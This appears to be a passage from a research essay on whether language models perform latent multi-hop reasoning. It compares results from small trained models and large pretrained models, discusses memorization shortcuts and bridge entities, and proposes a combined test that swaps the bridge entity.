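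The improvement is real, but each extra hop still lowers accuracy. If every hop had the same independent chance of success, Gemini's 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three, and Opus 4's 31% would imply about 17%. Both models score lower than these estimates. The two-hop and three-hop questions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but like the results from the small models, it suggests that a longer chain is more than a series of separate lookups.

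Greenblatt's example is harder to answer by association than many two-hop questions, because few texts would mention radon together with Tesla's age at death. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because that country often appears near her name, or because it is a common answer. They therefore exclude questions whose starting entity and answer may have appeared together in training.

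According to Balesni and colleagues, such memorization explains much, but not all, of pretrained models' success on two-hop questions. They add that searching a whole pretraining corpus for every relevant document is very hard, so some doubt remains even after filtering. Using invented facts avoids this problem, but it tests knowledge that the model acquired in an unusual way.

### Why small models may be too pessimistic or too optimistic

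Pretraining data is in some ways better suited to two-hop reasoning than the data used to train the small models. The failures Wang and colleagues found depend on facts that training never uses as a second hop. In ordinary text, a well-known fact appears in many forms and positions. A biography may give Michelle Obama's year of birth after her name, after "his wife" or after "the former First Lady", and training on the last two encourages the model to make the fact available in higher layers. So we should expect the second hop to fail less often on famous facts than on obscure ones. Balesni and colleagues' result with programming languages fits this, although they didn't vary how well known the facts were.

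Large models also have more layers. LLaMA 3 70B has 80, whereas an eight-layer model has little room for a second lookup after the bridge entity appears at layer 5. But extra depth doesn't seem to be enough. Back-patching corrected over half of LLaMA 3 70B's failures, by Biran and colleagues' generous count, and the gap Khandelwal and Pavlick measured stopped shrinking at that size. If a lack of layers were the main obstacle, one would expect a clearer improvement.

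The small experiments may also overstate how readily pretrained models build these circuits. The training data in the experiments contains thousands of examples of exactly the combination that the test requires, while ordinary text combines most facts rarely or never. A model trained on a random network of facts also has no way around the bridge entity, whereas one trained on real text can often answer well enough from associations and so has less to gain from building a circuit.

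Names are another difference. Most small experiments give each entity one token, and Balesni and colleagues also chose single-token names for their invented people. Wang and colleagues' model could still generalize with shared first and last names, but real names vary much more in length, and the bridge entity may be represented by a description that no single token captures. Both can make the task harder for the model. They can also hide the bridge entity from the logit lens, which reads one token at a time, and so make a staged process look direct.

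To show convincingly that a pretrained model uses the same circuit as the small ones, a study would need to combine several kinds of evidence on the same questions. The facts should be new to the model, so that it can't know the answer by association. The bridge entity should be readable before the answer, and replacing it with another entity should change the answer accordingly. Ye and colleagues ran that kind of swap in their small models. Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real programming languages would suit this test well, since replacing Scala with Python inside the model should make it name Python's creator.
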